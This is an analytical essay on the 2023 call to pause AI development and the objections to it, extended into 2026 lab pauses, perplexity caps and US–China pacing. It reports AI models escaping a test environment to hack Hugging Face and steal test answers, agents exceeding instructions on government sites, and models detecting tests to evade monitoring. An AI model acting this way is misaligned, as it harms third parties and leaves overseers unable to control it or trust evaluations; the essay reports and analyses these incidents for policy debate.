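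The Future of Life Institute (FLI) assumed the first case. It wrote in its FAQs that it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) assumes the second, on the grounds that any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. But a lab that stops alone is at a disadvantage in both cases. The cases differ in whether a lab would rather race while its rivals pause than pause with them.

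Whether a lab would see a benefit in racing alone depends a lot on how dangerous it thinks the next model is. A company that accepted Tallinn's estimate would see little to gain, because its own people would die with everyone else if things went wrong. But one that considered itself the careful company might think racing alone was best for both the world and its shareholders. Labenz suspected that every lab saw itself in roughly this way. If he was right, FLI was too optimistic about what a promise could do.

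### The labs' replies in 2023

When Tallinn spoke to Labenz, the labs had said very little about the letter. He recalled that Altman had approved of its spirit but had a reservation, which Tallinn couldn't remember. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Altman complained that the letter did not have enough "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had welcomed the discussion on a New York Times podcast but thought government intervention would be needed because the labs could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had mentioned the letter in his newsletter and explained why he had not done so a week earlier. As far as Tallinn knew, DeepMind and Anthropic had made no statement as companies.

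In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Time described their companies as the three most advanced, the same ones Tallinn had put in his first tier. Their signatures helped make the worry common knowledge, but the three men had still not said when they would slow down, and the statement did not mention a pause. Tallinn had given an actual pause a double-digit percentage chance, and it did not happen.

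### The calls and pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. By then its model Claude was contributing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But Anthropic would not pause alone, because it thought this would only change who led. According to Quartz, it wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

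Tallinn had taken comfort in how conspicuous large training runs were. Anthropic now warned that they are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, so a promise from the labs to pause is not enough. Quartz also noted that Anthropic had walked back an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, which had partly answered the question of when it would pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not believe the call was genuine. FLI had asked for a pause that was public, verifiable and included all key actors. Anthropic shared these conditions, but it described a future pause and did not begin one.

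Employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability.

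These signatories, about 98 percent of whom worked for four American companies, were much closer to the decisions than most of those who signed FLI's letter. But they asked for much less, and did not yet call on any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause. Still, Tallinn had hoped to create common knowledge, and people inside the labs were now doing it themselves, mostly under their own names.

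By then OpenAI had a more pressing reason to stop. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

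OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Its safety policy included a pledge to pause development at that level until it had better controls, as Nolan had reported in July. Unlike in 2023, then, OpenAI had said in advance when it would stop. It kept many Astra workloads paused, let others continue under stricter security, and had launched the model by 11 September. That is arguably consistent with the pledge, but OpenAI alone decided when its controls were good enough.

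Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer after incidents of its own, including one in which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026) reported this on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies brought in METR to review the incidents, but a review of the incidents does not confirm that training had stopped. They announced the pauses after the fact, and neither had asked the other to join. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

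At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI again paused training on its own later that month, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

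Condon placed the decision on 25 September, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart only on 23 October. On OpenAI's dates, the public heard about the pause five days after it began and about its end three weeks after the fact. The pause was therefore public only in a loose sense, and hardly verifiable. No government was about to make the other labs join in either, since President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

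These companies paused even though the two-lab example, in which a lab that pauses alone gets nothing, implies that none of them should have. They had far less to lose from a two-week pause than from a six-month one, and the break-ins had given them more to lose by carrying on. The pauses therefore give Tallinn part of the confidence he wanted, because they show that a leading lab can stop some of its most valuable work when it is frightened enough.

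Anthropic's next delay was closer to what FLI had asked for in 2023, because it applied to pretraining and came before anything had gone wrong. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months FLI wanted. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November and said Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

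Outsiders have a better chance of checking this delay than the earlier pauses. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have much the same access as its employees and could presumably notice if a large training run started early. But the delay falls as far short as the earlier pauses of meeting the condition that all key actors take part. Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and its rivals remain free to keep training.

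## Objections to the letter and the answers to them

The leading labs said little about the letter in the spring of 2023, but critics attacked it within days. Some thought extinction was a fantasy that drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Others thought extinction was so likely that a six-month pause was far too little to ask for.

### The wrong dangers

FLI's letter cited a 2021 study of the risks of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the study, disowned the letter that Friday. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic material, which they had proposed themselves. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

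Their deeper complaint was about who is responsible for the harms of AI, which "follow from the acts of people and corporations", according to the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. On this view, regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Worrying about how future AI might behave may distract the public from what companies are doing now. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

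Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the point in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each danger FLI had named, they offered a more ordinary one that was already hurting people. FLI feared flods of machine-made propaganda, but they argued that spreading lies is harder for propagandists than writing them. They worried more about people trusting chatbots too much. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to FLI's fear that all jobs would end, they pointed to companies already training image generators on artists' work without paying the artists. They feared hackers taking over a chatbot with access to someone's email, rather than rogue minds. They wrote that a pause on new models would fix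 none of these problems, and that exaggerating the models' power would help the companies that sell them.

FLI replied in its FAQs that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. FLI acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task. It thought sceptics should still worry, because researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons.

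This is a fair answer to the charge of neglect, and some of the rules FLI wanted, such as liability for harm that AI causes, would have covered products already on sale. But it doesn't answer the objection that the pause, the letter's main request, wouldn't apply to those products.

The charge of hype has held up poorly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that by November 2026 OpenAI's models had reached expert level in cybersecurity and were producing results on open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about security has held up much better. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the letter. The harm to the company was real and came from machines acting outside their developer's control, so both the letter's critics and its supporters can cite it.

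Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed "fever dreams about AGI" in 2023 but have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will start to improve itself. They still expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its abilities. They would spread the effort over many defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. Others still hold the older view. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than AI itself.

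### Too small a request

Yudkowsky, whose writing had first alarmed Tallinn, argued in Time that a pause was not enough. He and his colleagues set out the reasoning in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. In Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest within a year. A machine far more capable than people would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. If developers build such a machine with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On this view, a six-month pause would only delay the disaster by six months unless much stronger measures followed.

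Tallinn hardly disputed Yudkowsky's diagnosis, but he disagreed about tactics. He wanted a request that the labs could not call impossible. They ignored it anyway, though that doesn't show that a bolder request would have done better. By December 2026, he had moved towards Yudkowsky's position. In Dina's account, the moratorium he described to the BBC has no six-month limit.

Newer evidence also suggests that short delays achieve less than their length implies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new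 model for AI research does more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept it up throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what developers have to stop matters at least as much as how long they stop. FLI asked for a halt to training and expressly allowed other research to continue.

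### No plan for ending the pause

Labenz told Tallinn that perhaps the hardest objection to argue with was that there is no point in pausing if nobody can describe a path to safety. Tallinn answered in *Pausing the AI Revolution?* by comparing humanity to a patient: "Sorry, humanity. You have cancer." He said the prognosis was bad but not hopeless, and that a patient who survived could look forward to an amazing future. The comparison gives a reason to want a path to safety but doesn't describe one.

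Tallinn mainly suggested interpretability research and tests during training. Labenz added two ideas from recent papers. Developers could pretrain a model from the start on text chosen to reflect human preferences, so that it never became as alien, or they could get a small, more comprehensible model working properly and then enlarge it. Tallinn said the second idea would certainly not guarantee safety in the long run, but he thought it might make one more generation of models less dangerous.

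Unlike FLI in its FAQs, Tallinn never said outright that six months would be too short. But he first hoped for a "much better" place by the autumn, then dropped the "much", and he did not contradict Labenz's remark that this didn't sound like enough to end the pause.

The tests Tallinn wanted now exist on a much larger scale, but they may be becoming less useful. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to degrade further and models to get better at detecting when they are being trained or tested. Developers learn little from a test if the model behaves well because it has detected the test. Such behaviour is a practical version of the deception Tallinn feared most.

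His other answer was compute governance, and he compared pretraining to uranium enrichment. He thought it "probably a great thing to start from", and said that American subsidies for chip factories and limits on chip exports to China already made the problem easier. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the nuclear comparison fit poorly. A language model costs far less than a nuclear weapon, the price is falling, and the know-how is widespread. Someone had already compressed a version of Meta's LLaMA, comparable to GPT-3, to four gigabytes, small enough for a 2020 MacBook Air.

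The model that runs on a laptop is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Meta had to train it in a data centre before anyone could shrink it, and Tallinn proposed intervening during training. When Labenz asked about clusters of home computers, Tallinn replied that large data centres make frontier training much easier, and that without a pause one of the big labs would destroy the world first.

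A more serious problem is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI ability, whereas physics fixes the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs. A government would therefore have to keep lowering its compute limit and would eventually be policing quite ordinary computers. Tallinn half admitted this when he cited Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point or two every two years. Controls on compute can delay AI development, but they become harder to enforce over time.

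### Pachocki, Kaplan and what to limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit with a condition for lifting it, which FLI had not supplied. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text, agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

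A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability *p* to each token that comes next. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, so better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the newest models score under 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to more than 45 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is close to 50 percent by the same calculation.

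The first difficulty is comparing companies whose models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 30 percent more tokens. Its total loss is the same but is averaged over more tokens, so its loss per token is 0.69 when the other model's is 0.90. It appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone only because it cuts words into smaller pieces. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The two companies could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

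Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He agreed that loss has advantages, because it remains informative for years while other tests stop being useful, and developers can check it before reinforcement learning begins. But he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers can also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

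Kaplan's third objection, the one most directly relevant to safety, is that a cap on loss alone would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

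Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" and named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, so he and Kaplan are closer than the headlines suggest. They still differ on timing, because developers can check the loss before a model has its full abilities, while two of Kaplan's measures require a finished model. Tallinn thinks making the model is itself dangerous, so for him that could be too late.

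However, OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, though a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison. If OpenAI had accepted a cap near GPT-4's loss in 2023, it could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly said in 2023 that size was no longer the main source of progress, although they expected the gains to come from connecting models to other software. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so a limit that covered only reinforcement learning would fail too.

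Any such limit also lets companies accumulate better training methods, which they can apply all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on perplexity, because it does harm only if the later burst of progress takes away more time than the cap gained. The same calculation applies to FLI's proposed six-month pause.

### China

Tallinn called China an obvious counterargument. He answered that China did not seem to be in the race, or at least not as intensely as the American labs were racing each other, and that its government was unlikely to tolerate a company that released an uncontrollable model. He half joked that a chief executive who tried it might disappear. Labenz mentioned China's restrictions on video games, and Tallinn mentioned its restrictions on online teaching.

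These examples show that the Chinese government can restrain its technology companies. But they involve games and tutoring, so they are weak evidence of whether it would hold back a technology with military uses.

FLI answered that nobody wins by building a system they can't control, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The second claim is true if the leader is more than six months ahead, or if the follower depends on copying the leader and slows down when the leader stops. Tallinn did not extend the claim to longer periods. He said that over two years or more, the world would increasingly need international agreements on compute like those on nuclear weapons.

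By late 2026 people were discussing a longer slowdown, and China had become central to the debate. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls and coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so a slowdown by the United States alone would end too soon. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to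 race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

The proposal is weakest between the pause and the deal. The United States would be using up its lead during the talks, and China might prefer to stall. The plan to resume limits that danger, provided the United States notices early enough that the talks are failing. But Amodei's alternative of keeping ahead of China doesn't solve the problem either if he is wrong that careful developers can make the risks very small within the time America's lead allows.

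### No pause at all

In the interview, Tallinn named Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as prominent researchers who completely dismissed the risks. Ng's view was less settled than that. He doubted that AI could cause extinction, but he later told readers that he respected some of the people who argued it could, and so felt an obligation to make sure he understood their argument.

By Tallinn's account, LeCun argued that AI would not act as an agent with aims of its own, and that even if it did, nobody would be stupid enough to give it bad ones. Tallinn replied by citing programs from the previous few weeks in which developers had put GPT-4 in a loop, given it a goal and let it plan its own steps. One of these programs, BabyAGI, began as 105 lines of code. The maker of another, ChaosGPT, gave it destructive goals. ChaosGPT was incompetent, but Tallinn thought the same experiment with a GPT-6 might not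 be safe at all.

The first half of LeCun's argument has failed, since AI agents are now ordinary products. ChaosGPT also refutes the second half, but one user's prank is not evidence that companies will make the same choice. Tallinn's stronger reply was that training can give a model bad motives that nobody intended.

Others objected that a pause was unworkable. FLI's favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. It shows that scientists can stop and start again, but those biologists did not have billions of dollars depending on who finished first. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he wants governments to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk.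 Tallinn has also called the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction.

The remaining objection is that a pause could delay the cures Amodei went into AI hoping to speed up, and each year of delay could mean another year of deaths that AI might have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay would lead to roughly 30 million deaths, or about 0.4 percent of the people now alive. In expectation, the pause would save more of them than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. That is about one eighteenth of a single generation's risk at Tallinn's midpoint of 7 percent per generation, and about two fifths at his minimum of 1 percent.

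So the harm from delay is a weak argument against a six-month pause, unless one expects the pause to do almost nothing for safety. It is a much stronger argument against the many years Lifland wants. On the same assumptions, 7.5 percent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to be justified. Counting future generations makes the case for delay far stronger, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

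LeCun and Tallinn disagree about how likely extinction is, and little else in the dispute matters much until that is settled. Amodei shares enough of Tallinn's fear to want a slowdown, but they disagree about whether safety research needs ever newer models, which is a premise of Anthropic's strategy, and whether anyone can restrain rivals who would otherwise keep developing AI. Lifland trusts China no more than Amodei does, but he thinks the United States should find out what China would agree to before deciding that a pause is impossible.
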